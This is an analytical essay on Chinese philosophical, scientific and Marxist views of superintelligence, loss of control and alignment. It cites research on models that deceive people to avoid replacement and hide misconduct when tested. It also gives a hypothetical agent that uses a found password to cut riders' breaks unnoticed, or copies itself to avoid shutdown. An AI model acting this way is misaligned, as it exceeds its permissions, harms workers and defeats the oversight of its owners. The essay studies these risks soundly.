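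A red line, in their sense, is a prohibition that people set before a danger appears and then enforce through continuous monitoring. They compare it with Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, which describe how a robot behaves when it works properly. A red line has to hold when the robot doesn't. They picture a disaster in three stages: something triggers a fault, the AI starts to do harm, and the harm spreads until it threatens humanity. People can filter out dangerous triggers, catch faults quickly, or put obstacles between the fault and the catastrophe. The paper proposes four red lines:

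- AI must not have the ability to bypass or mislead human oversight of critical decisions.
- AI must not help anyone act against large numbers of people without their consent, for instance through mass surveillance or by seizing control of every self-driving car.
- AI must not change the operating rules of infrastructure unless human operators authorise it. It may distribute electricity according to set criteria, but it may not rewrite the criteria.
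- AI must not independently research technologies that endanger humanity or bring it no clear benefit.

Zeng and colleagues derive the rules on oversight, mass action and infrastructure from the three stages, but not the rule on research, even though that rule would do the most to delay superintelligence. Chinese and foreign scientists had agreed on an earlier list of five red lines in Beijing in March 2024. Zeng and colleagues call that list "somewhat ad hoc", and their own is arguably ad hoc too, though less so.

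They intend the red lines to bind the people around AI as well as AI itself, but they don't say which people. A developer, a user and a government could each break the rule on surveillance, and the paper doesn't assign responsibility among them or propose a penalty. It also leaves the exceptions to the consent requirement for later work to clarify. Approval could come from individuals or, indirectly, from democratic processes. Almost any government could claim such approval for its surveillance, so the rule would depend heavily on who checks that claim.

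### Zeng Yi in *People's Daily*

On 9 January 2026 *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's main newspaper, printed an exchange between Zeng and one of its commentators, Peng Fei. Peng began the piece, *为何全球关注超级人工智能* ("Why the world is watching superintelligence"), with the international statement of October 2025 calling for a halt to superintelligence development. He then raised the objection that earlier technological revolutions turned out well once the technology matured and governance caught up, and asked why this one would be different.

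Zeng replied that superintelligence is not comparable to any earlier tool, because it might think independently and surpass human intelligence. Its effects would go beyond areas such as employment, privacy and education. He named failed alignment and loss of control (失控) as the central risks, since even a small gap between a machine's goals and human values could become catastrophic in a sufficiently capable system. He also cited research in which existing models deceived people to avoid being replaced and hid misconduct when they detected they were being tested.

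Zeng argues that safety should be the "first principle" of superintelligence, like a gene that nobody can delete, and that developers should not weaken safeguards to preserve a model's abilities. He thinks repeated rounds of attack, defence and evaluation can deal with privacy leaks and false information, but he doubts that today's main alignment method, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, will work on superintelligence. Until a replacement exists, he would rather slow down a little and get the foundations right than rush humanity into a danger it can't escape.

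This demand is milder than the one in the statement Peng asked about. Zeng wants to slow down "slightly" (稍稍), and he doesn't say what evidence would show that the foundations were ready. He also gives consciousness more weight than his evidence supports. He calls general AI a tool and superintelligence something close to a living being, which would develop its own consciousness. But he would class the deceptive models in his examples as tools. These examples suggest that oversight can fail without consciousness, and that current models have already crossed the first of his red lines, which forbids even the ability to mislead overseers.

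The English excerpts in China Daily omit the Chinese text's sentence naming alignment failure and loss of control as the central risks, along with its examples of deceptive models. In Chinese, Zeng says that "developed countries" with advanced technology have a special duty to prevent reckless development. The English version has only "countries with advanced AI technologies". Because China officially calls itself a developing country, a Chinese reader could take the duty to fall on the United States and its allies, while an English reader would naturally include China.

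### Values that humans and machines would shape together

Most alignment research aims only to have machines learn human values. Zeng, Zhao Feifei and colleagues (2025) argue in *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society* that this is not enough for superintelligence. People can't usefully rate answers they don't understand. Researchers have tried using a weaker AI to supervise a stronger one, and in one experiment supervision by a GPT-2-level model brought out much of GPT-4's ability. But a stronger model might deceive its weaker supervisor, and a superintelligence might see no reason to keep learning from one.

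They also think that human values are the wrong final target for alignment. Zeng, Lu and Sun (2023), in *Principles on Symbiosis for Natural Life and Living AI*, had predicted that humans would probably no longer be at the top of the "intelligence pyramid". In the 2025 paper, Zeng and colleagues see no good reason why a superintelligence would keep conventional human values. They expect it to ask for privacy, dignity and a right to exist. Under what they call "super co-alignment", people would have to change too, and the two sides would work out the values of a shared society together.

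In the external part of the plan, people keep the final decision, with help from automated systems that find and explain conflicts between a model's values and human ones. In the internal part, engineers would give the machine a sense of self, beginning with its own body, its experiences and the effects of its actions. It would then learn to tell itself from others, infer what they think, and feel something of what they feel. Zeng and colleagues base this sequence on the view that human morality is an extension of the care mammals show their young. They want to begin while AI is still controllable, much as one teaches a child.

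Zeng and colleagues use the ideas of Wang Yangming, a Ming dynasty Confucian philosopher, to explain the fault in present methods. Wang taught that the mind is originally without good or evil, that both appear once intentions stir, and that people can tell them apart. They compare an untrained model to this original mind. In their account, training on human data introduces good and evil. Human feedback is supposed to teach the model to tell them apart, but they argue that it can't, because current AI processes information without understanding it. The comparison is less helpful than it looks, because Wang thought people know good from evil innately, and an untrained network has no such knowledge to recover. Engineers would still have to put the moral sense in, which Zeng hoped to avoid by having it develop from within.

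Zhao Tingyang would probably regard the whole internal plan as a mistake, since he thinks the danger begins when a machine becomes aware of itself. Zeng wants to create that awareness deliberately because he thinks empathy depends on it. He acknowledges one part of the problem in his paper, that a machine that understands people's minds well is also better at deceiving them. Empathy doesn't guarantee peaceful behavior either, since people have plenty of it and still fight wars, often out of loyalty to those they feel most for.

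Shared values raise another difficulty because people whose values are supposed to change through contact with superintelligence need some way to tell moral progress from manipulation. If a machine persuaded everyone to accept its own values, society would be in perfect agreement, and to the people in it this would look like co-alignment. Zeng and colleagues keep human decision-making as a safeguard, but it has the same weakness as the deliberation in the Fudan contracts, because AI would already have influenced the people who decide.

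They acknowledge that none of this guarantees harmony, because failure by either humans or machines would ruin the whole effort. Co-alignment therefore has more ways to fail than one-way alignment, which needs only the machine to behave as intended. The philosopher Xia Yonghong also wants to replace alignment with symbiosis. Xia's *The Paradigm of Ethical Governance of Artificial Intelligence* bases "value symbiosis" on mutual benefit and mutual recognition. Mutual benefit has the same problem as Wang and Ma's game theory, since a superintelligence might need nothing from humans.

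### Losing first place

Song Bing, who directs the Berggruen Institute's China Center, edited *Intelligence and Wisdom*, the collection to which Zhao and Zeng both contributed. The Chinese edition has 17 contributors. According to the contents list in Warp, Weft, and Way's *New Book*, the English edition is a selection of only nine chapters after the introduction, and Zeng's is not among them. Several contributors to the English edition, such as Stephen Angle and Robin Wang, teach in the United States.

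In *Applying Ancient Chinese Philosophy To Artificial Intelligence*, Song offers three explanations for why AI has caused less panic in China than in the West. The first is that Confucianism, Daoism and Buddhism don't put humans above everything else. Confucians and Daoists place humanity between heaven and earth, as part of an order it must respect, and Buddhists regard humans as one kind of sentient being among many. Daoist stories are full of immortals, so an AI could be one more superior being. The second is the influence of the *I Ching*, or *Book of Changes*, which treats change as the normal condition of the world. The third is that all three traditions emphasize self-cultivation, which for Song means that people who want moral machines should first examine themselves.

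Some contributors go further and find AI a place in the moral order. Yao Zhongqiu's title, 人工智能，吾与也, adapts a line by the eleventh-century philosopher Zhang Zai, who called all people his siblings and all things his companions. Gai Fei finds a precedent for cyborgs in Daoist alchemists, who, according to an excerpt from the book *Machine Decision Is Not Final* that Big Think (2025) published, gave up plants for minerals and metals in the hope of an immortal body. (Several Tang emperors probably died of such elixirs, which makes this an odd source of reassurance.)

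In his chapter "The Artificial Intelligence Challenge and the End of Humanity", Li Chenyang, a philosopher who works in Singapore, puts humanity "at the exit door" of its distinctiveness. By "end" he means both a finish and a purpose. In his account, Copernicus moved humans from the centre of the universe, Darwin made them one species among others, and Freud cast doubt on their rationality. That left little but intelligence to set them apart, and AI is taking that away too. Of the Confucians Li considers, Mencius thought humans were special because they have a heart that can't bear others' suffering, and Xunzi thought it was because they have a sense of what is right and can form communities. Li argues that engineers could build either into a machine. In his view, the idea of a human essence ends but the species continues, possibly merged with AI. He thinks people have little to mourn, since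 they never had the essence they imagined.

He nevertheless says that advanced AI must have benefiting humanity as its main goal. Here he uses "end" in its other sense, because people make AI for their own purposes and are responsible for what they make. He wants to combine a Mencian rule against hurting people, which would suit a medical robot, with Xunzian rules of conduct, like the traffic laws that driverless cars obey. The Confucian idea of graded love helps him avoid a contradiction. Mencius taught affection for family, care for people in general, and a sparing regard for things. Parents can put their own child first without believing that the child is objectively better than other children. Similarly, people could put humanity first without claiming to be unique, and could treat an AI as a moral being without treating it as an equal.

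This answer is better than it first appears, but an AI that learned graded love might put its own kin first, and its closest kin would be copies of itself. Li could reply that engineers would make humans its first concern. But he assumes they can build AI to specification, which people who worry about loss of control dispute.

### People first, then machines

Tang Shiqi, dean of Peking University's School of International Studies, gives a political version of Song's point about self-cultivation. In August 2026 *Qunzhong*, a Party journal in Jiangsu province, published Tang's essay *当机器开始思考，人类如何与之相处？* ("When machines begin to think, how should humans live with them?"). Tang believes that AI already exceeds the best human minds in logical rigour and breadth of information. People still have intuition, morality, emotion and taste, but he refuses to say that they always will. In his view, AI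 mirrors human intelligence because it learns from what humans have written, and it may think further and more thoroughly than they do.

The world it reflects contains domination, deceit, plunder, hatred and war. Tang argues that people must therefore first build genuinely humane relations among themselves, and that until then their relations with AI will be complicated and dangerous. Zeng similarly says that models learn bad behaviour from the internet. Zeng's version leads to practical work, such as choosing training data carefully, while Tang's is much harder to act on because no society has ever met his condition. Tang doesn't suggest that AI developers should wait until one does. He does identify a risk that engineers can't fix, which is that a perfectly obedient AI would still serve people who hate each other.

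David Daokui Li and Shuyu Wu of Tsinghua University give the most alarming account. In *A Grand Global Collaboration*, they call AI a new species that is already forming a society, and a greater danger than nuclear weapons or climate change. They expect AI to take control without conquest, by becoming indispensable. As they describe it, machines run power grids that their operators no longer fully understand, commanders approve decisions that software has effectively made, and the information people see shapes what they want. Each step is harmless or even useful, but together they may become impossible to reverse.

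That argument is plausible, and it doesn't require AI to be a species. Li and Wu nonetheless claim that AI is already conscious. They reason that anything that acts on autonomous objectives has subjective awareness, and they see such objectives in chatbots that flatter users to keep them talking and refuse some requests. By that definition, a chess program might be conscious. Training better explains the flattery and refusals, as Li and Wu partly admit when they attribute the drive for users' attention to commercial logic.

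Their answer comes from what they call the classical Chinese philosophy of coexistence, which they contrast with a Western philosophy of conquering animals, peoples and rivers. Rivers are a poor example, since Chinese tradition honours Yu the Great for taming the floods, and the Dujiangyan waterworks have diverted the Min River for more than two thousand years. Li and Wu also want a "Grand AI Constitution", in which humanity would decide the basic character of AI, and a regular convention at which humans would negotiate with AI as an equal. It's hard to see how both could work, because if humans choose whether AI is selfish or altruistic, they have largely chosen AI's negotiating position.

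### Scientists and the "superbrain"

Huang Tiejun, a computer scientist at Peking University who chairs the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, once hoped for something closer to succession than coexistence. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI*, by Logogram, describes a 2015 article in which Huang saw no fundamental barrier to a machine "superbrain" surpassing the human brain. He hoped the superbrain would be less narrow-minded than people, and that humanity could overcome its physical limits by merging into the superbrain's evolution. He admitted that he might be too optimistic and did not yet know whether angels or devils would arrive.

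Huang later put more weight on the dangers. In 2021 he and six colleagues published a paper on countermeasures to the risks of general AI, and in 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause on training models more powerful than GPT-4. By mid-2025 he was saying that people should build stronger shields rather than blunt the spear for fear of its sharpness. Logogram points out that Huang's academy has produced little safety research. Huang still describes general AI as the guardian and expander of civilisation, and says it would spread into space while humans watch over the earth.

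Two other senior scientists in Logogram's survey are more concerned with control. Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, proposes an "AI-45° Law" under which safety and capability should advance equally, like a line at 45 degrees on a graph. The two have no common unit, so the law works better as a slogan than as a rule, but Zhou's laboratory does some of China's best work on testing for dangerous capabilities. Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University, one of the founders of AI research in China, said in 2022 that people had expected to lose control of robots only when they approached human intelligence, but had already lost it while machines were still rudimentary. He sees a conflict between intelligence and obedience, since a more intelligent machine needs some freedom. He has also speculated that fully aligning a language model would require giving it self-awareness, which is close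 to Zeng's view, but he considers this unnecessary.

These scientists mostly made their remarks in Chinese to Chinese audiences, so they can't have been mainly trying to impress foreigners. Logogram finds some of the views fuzzy, as if no determined critic had ever challenged them.

### Does tradition explain the difference?

Big Think's excerpt cites studies in which China scores high on acceptance of robots and low on fear of AI, so there is reasonable evidence for the attitudes Song is trying to explain. But these studies describe the public, while Song's evidence consists mostly of classical texts and the opinions of philosophers. Connecting the two would require showing that Chinese people who hold Daoist or Buddhist ideas fear AI less than those who don't, and Song doesn't report any study that shows this.

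Song's essay also contains evidence against the explanation. She says that Confucian scholars seem to be the most alarmed, because robots that care for the elderly threaten the family bonds on which Confucian ethics rests. She adds that respect for nature could justify suppressing AI because it is artificial. Philosophers who doubt that machines will surpass human intelligence have a reason to stay calm that doesn't depend on the *I Ching*. Zhao bases his political remedy on the classical idea of *tianxia*, yet he is the volume's most pessimistic contributor.

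*Machine Decision Is Not Final* disputes this explanation. Its editors note that early Daoists criticized machines and that the *Zhuangzi*, a founding text of Daoism, warns against clever devices. In the passage they cite, a gardener refuses a water-lifting machine because it would spoil his simplicity. Li Chenyang discusses the same passage but favors using the machine. Other Chinese thinkers were enthusiastic about technology, and Buddhists were among the first to use printing. A tradition this varied can support nearly any attitude to AI. The editors add that claims of a natural affinity between Chinese philosophy and AI can serve business interests and geopolitical ambitions.

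At a talk that the Berggruen Institute summarised, a Professor Zhang argued that philosophers' disdain for technology never effectively held back invention in dynastic China. If the classics had so little influence on invention, they may not have much influence on what people fear today.

Xue Lan, a leading scholar of AI governance at Tsinghua University, offers a rival explanation based on history rather than philosophy. In an interview with *People's Daily* that Pekingnology (2026) translated, he says that Europeans and Americans lived through the earlier industrial revolutions and remember the pain, whereas the technologies were already mature when they reached China. This may be part of the answer, but China has painful memories of its own, including of state enterprises laying off tens of millions of workers around the turn of the century. It would help to test both theories against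 Singapore and Taiwan, which share much of the classical heritage, and against the many countries that industrialised late but have no Confucian past.

Xue's own views show that public optimism reveals little about what experts think. He calls AI a possible partner but insists that humanity keep ultimate control, names loss of control as the most worrying kind of risk, and wants to prevent AI from improving itself without human engineers. Classical phrases also reveal little about where an idea came from. Huang ended his 2015 article on the superbrain by translating into Classical Chinese Alan Turing's line that we can see only a short way ahead but find plenty there to do.

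## Marxist accounts: machines, capital and who controls them

Xue Lan wants humanity to keep ultimate control of AI, and few of the philosophers and scientists discussed so far would disagree. A Marxist would object to the word "humanity", because some people can control a technology while others don't. A courier whose phone tells her where to go next doesn't control the software behind it, and neither do her coworkers. The software is working properly, but it belongs to a company that uses it to get more deliveries out of her.

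Xu Jingyi (2025), of Jilin University's school of Marxism, calls this the "super-exploitation" of gig workers in *马克思机器体系理论视域下人工智能技术资本主义应用困境研究* (on Marx's theory of machinery and the capitalist use of AI). Xu and many colleagues hold that people lose control of machines because of the relations of production under which they use them, above all because of who owns the machines. If so, loss of control is a social problem long before it becomes a technical one, and a safety technique that made AI obey its owner would not change the courier's situation.

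### Marx on machinery

The main source is Marx's economic manuscripts of 1857–58, which readers abroad usually know as the *Grundrisse*. The relevant pages deal with fixed capital, the part of a capitalist's wealth that sits in machines and buildings and stays in use through many rounds of production. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. With a hand tool, the skill is in the worker. In an automatic system of machinery, the skill has moved into the machine, which Marx describes as "itself the virtuoso". The worker steps aside and watches.
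2. That skill came from people. Nature builds no locomotives or telegraphs, which Marx calls "organs of the human brain, created by the human hand". They contain knowledge that a whole society has accumulated. Once such knowledge directly runs production, Marx calls it the general intellect.
3. This shared knowledge enters the factory as somebody's private property. The worker meets it as a foreign power that sets the pace of work and may soon do without her.
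4. Capital keeps cutting the labour that each product requires, yet goes on measuring wealth in labour time. Marx expected this contradiction to break capitalism, after which free time would become the measure of wealth.

Only the third step is about ownership. The first would also happen in a cooperative or a ministry, and it matters for control because a worker who only watches may lose the ability to assess and correct the process. Li Qiang's glossary entry counts that ability as part of control. Marx therefore describes a way of losing control that doesn't depend on capital, though most of the Chinese authors concentrate on the way that does.

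They usually add a passage from the first volume of *Capital*, published ten years later, about the English workers who smashed steam looms in the early nineteenth century. Marx says the workers needed time and experience to learn to distinguish the machine from its use by capital, and to attack that use instead of the machine. Liu Fangxi and Wang Shuixing, two of the main authors on AI, both quote the passage.

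### From the spinning mule to the language model

Chen Junkun's *Artificial Intelligence and the Realization of General Intelligence* applies the manuscripts to AI almost line by line. Chen works at Fudan's Institute of Marxism Studies, and the Chinese original appeared in the last 2025 issue of *Marxism Studies* (马克思主义研究). Nineteenth-century machines contained narrow knowledge, since a spinning mule could only spin. Chen thinks Marx nevertheless saw that intellect was becoming general in two senses. It would apply to every kind of task, as language, memory and abstraction do, and it would exist in objects outside anyone's head. Large language models, such as Chen's example DeepSeek, fit both descriptions much better than anything Marx saw.

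Chen also sees AI as the newest form of fixed capital. Firms develop it to get more surplus value (what workers produce beyond their own wages), so Chen expects it to worsen working conditions in the short term. Chen writes that AI is becoming a material force that "rules over us, is out of our control", words taken from *The German Ideology*, which Marx and Engels drafted in 1845–46. They were describing how, under the division of labour, people's combined activity, planned by no one, becomes a power over them that they can't direct. A market can produce this kind of loss of control even if no machine has a purpose of its own.

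The Marxist account of capital is a serious theory of how a process can pursue an end that nobody chose. Marx called self-expanding value an "automatic subject", and Chen compares the general intellect to it. A company's managers may privately care about many things, but if they neglect profit for long, investors will move to a company that doesn't. Foreign writers sometimes explain AI that pursues the wrong goal by comparing it to a corporation, and a Marxist could say that corporations had this problem first.

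Liu Fangxi (2025), of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, makes the sharpest case in *自动社会机械大脑* ("The automatic social mechanical brain"). Liu thinks people have had three instruments for producing intelligence:

| Instrument | Biological | Social | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| An individual's brain | Yes | No | Yes |
| Writing, mathematics and other symbols | No | Yes | No |
| The computer | No | Yes | Yes |

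Steam-powered machinery replaced the craftsman's personal know-how with physics and mathematics, which people store and share in symbols. Computers are now taking over the handling of those symbols. ChatGPT's makers built it from internet text, so Liu regards its intelligence as still human, but as a social product of many people rather than the personal intelligence of one.

Liu thinks people mistake AI for something non-human because it works by itself. A worker on an assembly line feels ruled by the line in a way that a farmer doesn't feel ruled by a hoe, but Liu argues that the real threat to the worker is the minority who command the machines through big capital. In Liu's view, blaming the machine turns a sociological problem into an ontological one (本体论问题) and draws the majority's attention away from the owners. Liu expects conflict between classes rather than between humans and a new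 species, and sees white-collar unemployment as the serious danger. Liu doesn't name Zhao Tingyang or Yang Qingfeng, who use a different Chinese word for "ontological", but the criticism would apply to both.

Liu calls this error the "Luddite fallacy". Economists instead use that term for the belief that labour-saving machines cause lasting unemployment, a belief Liu comes close to sharing.

I expect most engineers would accept Liu's account of where a language model's ability comes from. But we can't tell what a system will do just from where its ability came from. An army consists entirely of people and can still turn on the government that raised it. Some machine abilities also owe little to stored human knowledge. AlphaGo Zero, a successor to the program that beat Lee Sedol, learned Go in 2017 by playing against itself, without studying human games. Liu could answer that people wrote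 the program and chose the rules. That makes AlphaGo Zero a human product, but it doesn't show that people can direct everything they make.

Wen Xu (2025), also at Fudan, focuses on data in *对象化数智劳动* ("Objectified digital-intelligent labour"). Wen argues that everything that goes into a large model is the stored result of people's earlier digital activity, which a company then takes as its own. Wen sees a contradiction between the model's public character, as infrastructure everyone needs, and the private monopoly over it.

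### Alienation, old and new

Marx's earlier word for such situations was alienation. In his 1844 manuscripts, he argued that workers make things that belong to someone else, and that the more they make, the more power these things have over them. Workers are also estranged from their own work, because they do it on another person's terms.

Sun Weiping, a philosopher at Shanghai University, argued in *Social Sciences in China* in 2020 that AI brings a new form of alienation. The English version, *Artificial Intelligence and the New Alienation of Human Beings* (Sun, 2022), describes people becoming "vassals" and "slaves" of a high-speed intelligent social system that dominates them openly or covertly. As machines take over work, the "digital poor" drop out of the economy altogether, which leaves their existence "empty and absurd". This is arguably worse than what Marx described, because factory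 workers could strike when owners needed their labour, and people the economy doesn't need have no such bargaining power.

Wang Shuixing (2022), of Jiangxi Normal University, replied in *人工智能与马克思人的本质的"新确证"* that AI is a "new confirmation" of the human essence. For Marx, people show what they are through what they make, so Wang treats an intelligent machine as evidence of human creative power. Wang blames alienation on capital rather than AI, and sees the new alienation as only an interlude in history's advance. But Wang also says that alienation will last through the whole transition to communism and that AI won't end it by itself, so the interlude could easily outlast everyone now alive.

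Other authors are closer to Sun. *人工智能时代人的多重异化问题探究* (2025), an article on "multiple alienation", warns that self-aware superintelligence could take alienation a stage further. In *走向人机共生的精神文明新形态*, Xiang Jiuyu (2026) of Wuhan University generally welcomes human–machine symbiosis but fears a "reversal of sovereignty" (主权反转) as people depend more on machines and let machines into their thinking. In *社会生产的自动化及其后果* ("The automation of social production and its consequences"), Hu Daping and Wang Xiaochun (2026) of Nanjing University think a structure independent of human intervention is about to emerge, though they regard it as one more stage of industrial automation.

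Loss of control in these accounts doesn't require a machine to escape. It resembles the "passive" loss of control that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* leaves aside. The Marxists add that people would keep handing over decisions because the person who decides to automate often isn't the person who loses control.

### The singularity as superstition

The singularity is the supposed point at which machine intelligence overtakes human intelligence and rapidly advances beyond human understanding. Liu Fangxi treats belief in it as a kind of religion. Engels held that religion reflects, in fantastic form, the outside forces that rule people's lives, first natural forces and later social ones. Liu similarly argues that people who feel powerless before AI imagine a superhuman being, when they are facing social power that others have monopolised. Liu also compares some singularity theorists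 to alchemists, because they expect intelligence to pour out once somebody finds an ultimate code.

This may explain why the singularity appeals to people, but it can't show that they are wrong. People can misinterpret a real danger, as many did when they explained epidemics as divine punishment.

*基于ChatGPT的人工智能奇点论反思* (2024), on ChatGPT and singularity theory, argues more directly that singularity theorists mistake automaticity (自动性) for autonomy (自主性). A lift is automatic, but it doesn't decide where to go. On this account, treating data as experience and algorithms as consciousness leaves out the social and historical content of human intelligence. The distinction is useful, but it offers less reassurance than it seems to, because an AI agent can do damage without being autonomous in the full human sense.

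Wang Shuixing's 2022 article cites the sociologist Anthony Giddens in classing the singularity, the end of humanity and total unemployment as "counterfactual" risks. Wang evidently means that they run contrary to how history works. Giddens's use of the word was closer to a warning that nobody can gain experience of the most catastrophic risks, because once something goes wrong it is too late. On that reading, if extinction is a counterfactual risk, that is a reason to prepare for it.

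Marxist scholars also have a doctrinal reason to reject the idea that machines could replace people. Marx held that only human labour creates value, and Wang Shuixing (2021) says in *人工智能的马克思劳动价值论审思* that admitting AI can fully replace labour would negate this theory, and with it the foundations of classical Marxism. A scholar committed to the theory therefore has a motive to deny that AI could do this, whatever engineers report, so the denial is weak evidence about AI. The denial may also be unnecessary, because Marx's manuscripts suggest that production without workers would bring the end of value, which a Marxist could accept without giving up the theory.

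Not all Marxists dismiss the topic. In *基于马克思的"机器体系"叙事逻辑建构智能时代新型人机关系*, a paper on Marx's account of machinery and human–machine relations, Wang Yaqi (2026) asks directly whether AI could surpass human intelligence and turn against it. Wang concludes that AI is essentially a technical artefact, but that its intelligence brings many uncertainties. Tu and Zhu (2026), in *The Civilizational Narrative of the Governance Logic*, take a middle position in which AI both enables people and replaces them. Chen goes furthest, suggesting that it may be premature to ask whether AI has become a subject, but that it might become one. Chen also criticises other readers of Marx for assuming that technology is only an instrument.

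### "Forever a tool"

On 15 July 2026 *Qiushi*, the Party's main theory journal, published *让技术永远成为人的工具* ("Let technology forever be a tool of people"), a commentary under the pen name Wen Ping (2026). Wen argues against people who think algorithms can and should run business, society and institutions. Citing Marx, Wen replies that machines are human powers in the form of objects, and that they should extend people's abilities and free their labour. In Wen's view, AI remains materialised labour and an extension of human intellect, however complex the model.

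Wen still worries that if AI decides who gets information, resources and opportunities, and the public can neither understand nor question how it does so, people will become "data nodes" and society a giant testing ground. Wen proposes laws on data collection, algorithmic decisions and model evaluation, ethics review from research to deployment, accountability for companies, and better public understanding of AI. Wen also draws on the *Book of Changes*, which distinguishes the Way (道) from the implement (器), to argue that people should use the Way to govern the implement, and that an implement that replaces the Way destroys it.

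Wen's article retains strikingly little of Marx. It keeps his view of the machine as a human product but doesn't mention capital, ownership or class, and a European regulator could accept most of its remedies. This approach probably suits a government that wants private companies to build advanced AI under its supervision, and it makes the article more practical than many of the academic ones.

Wen's tool view also leaves unclear whether AI is a tool by nature, so that nobody needs to keep it one, or only as long as people work to keep it one. In the second case, AI's nature doesn't guarantee that it will remain a tool. Marxists can explain better than most how it could stop being one, since alienation is the condition in which something people made for their own use comes to rule them, but this explanation also means that calling AI a tool is no reassurance.

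Wang Weiguang, a former president of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, concludes that people who can create AI will surely be able to control it. His article in the fourth 2026 issue of *Marxist Philosophy* is based on talks he gave that April and July, and Cowhig (2026) posted a translation in November as *Limitations of AI 'Intelligence' and Marxist Philosophy*. Wang argues that human thought is social, historical, rooted in practice and aware of itself, and that AI is none of these. He accepts that AI can greatly surpass human thought, but believes AI will struggle to replace it completely because human thought keeps developing too.

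Marx is a strange authority for that conclusion, because his economic theory is largely about people who can't control what they create. The *Communist Manifesto* compares bourgeois society to a sorcerer who can no longer control the spirits he called up. Wang could reply that people will regain control under communism, but that would leave open whether they can control AI before then.

### Capital's civilization and labour's civilization

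Wang Shuixing returns to the question of ownership in *The Internal Logic of Intelligent Society, a Community with a Shared Future*, distinguishing "capital's civilization", in which capital dominates labour, from "labour's civilization", in which labour masters capital. The unofficial English translation comes from the Marxism Research Network, a site associated with the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, and doesn't identify the original journal. Wang mentions China's Global Governance Initiative, so the text dates from September 2025 or later.

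Wang concedes that AI may pose an existential risk when people use it according to the logic of capital. To support this, Wang quotes a sentence about AI turning from a problem of knowledge into an ontological problem that could endanger humanity's existence. The wording is probably Zhao Tingyang's, but Zhao feared a machine that became conscious, while Wang uses the sentence to describe how people might use AI under capitalism.

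Socialist ownership is supposed to change this risk in two ways. Wang says that if the state owns all the means of production, including public data, computing power will belong to society rather than serve private interests. Algorithms, which express the intentions of capital under capitalism, will then express the collective will of the people. Liu Haijun (2021) argues in *人工智能的文明作用及其发展悖论* that only public ownership can end the paradoxes of AI, such as people gaining more power over nature through machines while becoming enslaved by things.

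Part of Wang's case is true by definition, because Wang says a society with exploitation doesn't count as an "intelligent society" and then says digital capitalism can never build one. Wang's more substantial claim is about China, but China doesn't meet Wang's condition. Wang acknowledges that China has "intelligent capital", wants the state to encourage its innovation while preventing its "disorderly expansion", and expects socialism and capitalism to coexist for a long time. DeepSeek grew out of a private hedge fund, and its models are also fixed capital in Chen's terms.

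The phrase "collective will" also leaves out a step between public ownership and workers' control. A ministry could own a delivery platform and give its riders no more say than a private company does. Public ownership would help riders control the software only if they could overrule the officials who ran it, and Wang doesn't describe how they could.

### One incident, two explanations

Suppose a food-delivery platform asks an AI agent to reduce late deliveries. The agent is allowed to assign orders but not to change working hours. It finds a manager's password in a log file, opens the scheduling system and shortens the riders' rest breaks. Late deliveries fall, and for two weeks nobody notices what the agent did.

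A Marxist using Chen's and Wen Xu's categories would begin with the riders. The agent is fixed capital, and part of its skill comes from records of the riders' past trips. It is now an alien power over them that takes more labour from them in the same working day. The agent broke the manager's rule, but it served the company's purpose in buying it. On this account, the riders had no control even before the agent touched the password, because they never had any say over the schedule. A remedy would give them a say, ultimately by changing who owns the platform.

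Someone who thinks in terms of misaligned goals would begin with the agent. The company intended something like "fewer late deliveries within the rules", but training made the agent good at reducing late deliveries, and it treated the ban on changing hours as an obstacle. It also had access to a password it shouldn't have been able to read. On this view, the remedies are tighter permissions, better training, tests that tempt the agent to cheat, and monitoring that catches violations in less than two weeks.

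Both explanations fit, but two changes to the story show how they differ. If the manager had told the agent to shorten the breaks, the riders would be just as tired, but the agent would have been following orders and there would be no misalignment to explain. If the agent had copied itself across the company's servers to avoid a shutdown, the owner would have lost money and nobody would have gained. Marxist categories can explain why a company under competitive pressure deployed a poorly tested agent, but not why the agent copied itself.

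### Would another owner have prevented it?

Ownership doesn't obviously change what training puts into a neural network. If the riders had owned the platform as a cooperative, they might not have bought the agent, or might have tested it longer. But if they had given it the same target and access, it could have found the same password.

Like AI systems, factories can pursue a measure instead of its purpose, even when no capitalist owns them. Soviet planners measured factory output in tonnes, and Khrushchev complained that factories made chandeliers as heavy as possible. Chernobyl, the disaster that Weng of the Central Party School uses as his warning for AI, happened at a state-owned reactor.

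The Marxist authors discussed here do not directly answer this objection. Wang Shuixing comes closest, arguing in 2022 that people who can create AI can create institutions to govern it, but this assumes the point in dispute. Wang concedes in the same article that relying too heavily on immature AI could have severe and unpredictable consequences, a concession that does not depend on capitalism. Wen Ping's ethics reviews and traceable systems would help regardless of who owned the AI.

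Yuan Wei (2021) argues in *人工智能：统治人类还是服务人类？* ("AI: to rule or to serve humanity?") that AI's benefits and risks both come from how it is applied, which the mode of production ultimately decides. This supports a partial reply. Owners who didn't depend on profit could delay a release, and people who would bear the harm could veto it. A system could still have an unwanted goal, but it might be less likely to be given control of anything important. This seems to be the most defensible version of the claim that ownership changes the risk, and it is much weaker than the claim that only socialism can make AI safe.

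The two approaches can also lead to opposite policies. In *人工智能时代劳动解放的限度与效度*, on the limits of labour's liberation in the age of AI, Liu Weibing and Li Wenbo (2025) value open-source communities because these communities resist capital's monopoly over intellect and may help workers regain the means of production, though the authors doubt that they can break capital's hold. A Marxist would see a model's few owners as the danger, but someone worried about misaligned goals may prefer that a dangerous model stay with a few owners who can withdraw it, because nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

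### Socialist states in the race

The partial reply works only if socialist developers can wait, but states compete with each other, as companies do. The Soviet Union had no private arms manufacturers but still raced the United States to build nuclear weapons.

Gao Qiqi (2024), of East China University of Political Science and Law, gives a Marxist account that blames the United States. In *从独占幻想到全球共享* ("From the fantasy of monopoly to global sharing"), Gao says that American elites fantasise about keeping "singularity productivity", the new productive power of widely applied AI, to themselves. Gao argues that this closes off the system on which capitalism depends and could bring capitalism's general crisis first to the developed West. Gao concludes that China must innovate, break the blockade and share the results with developing countries. Zhao Le and Mi Huaquan (2025) likewise say in *人类智能文明新形态*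 ("A new form of human intelligent civilisation") that capitalism has a head start in AI, although socialism offers more room for development, and that latecomers have to work out how to catch up.

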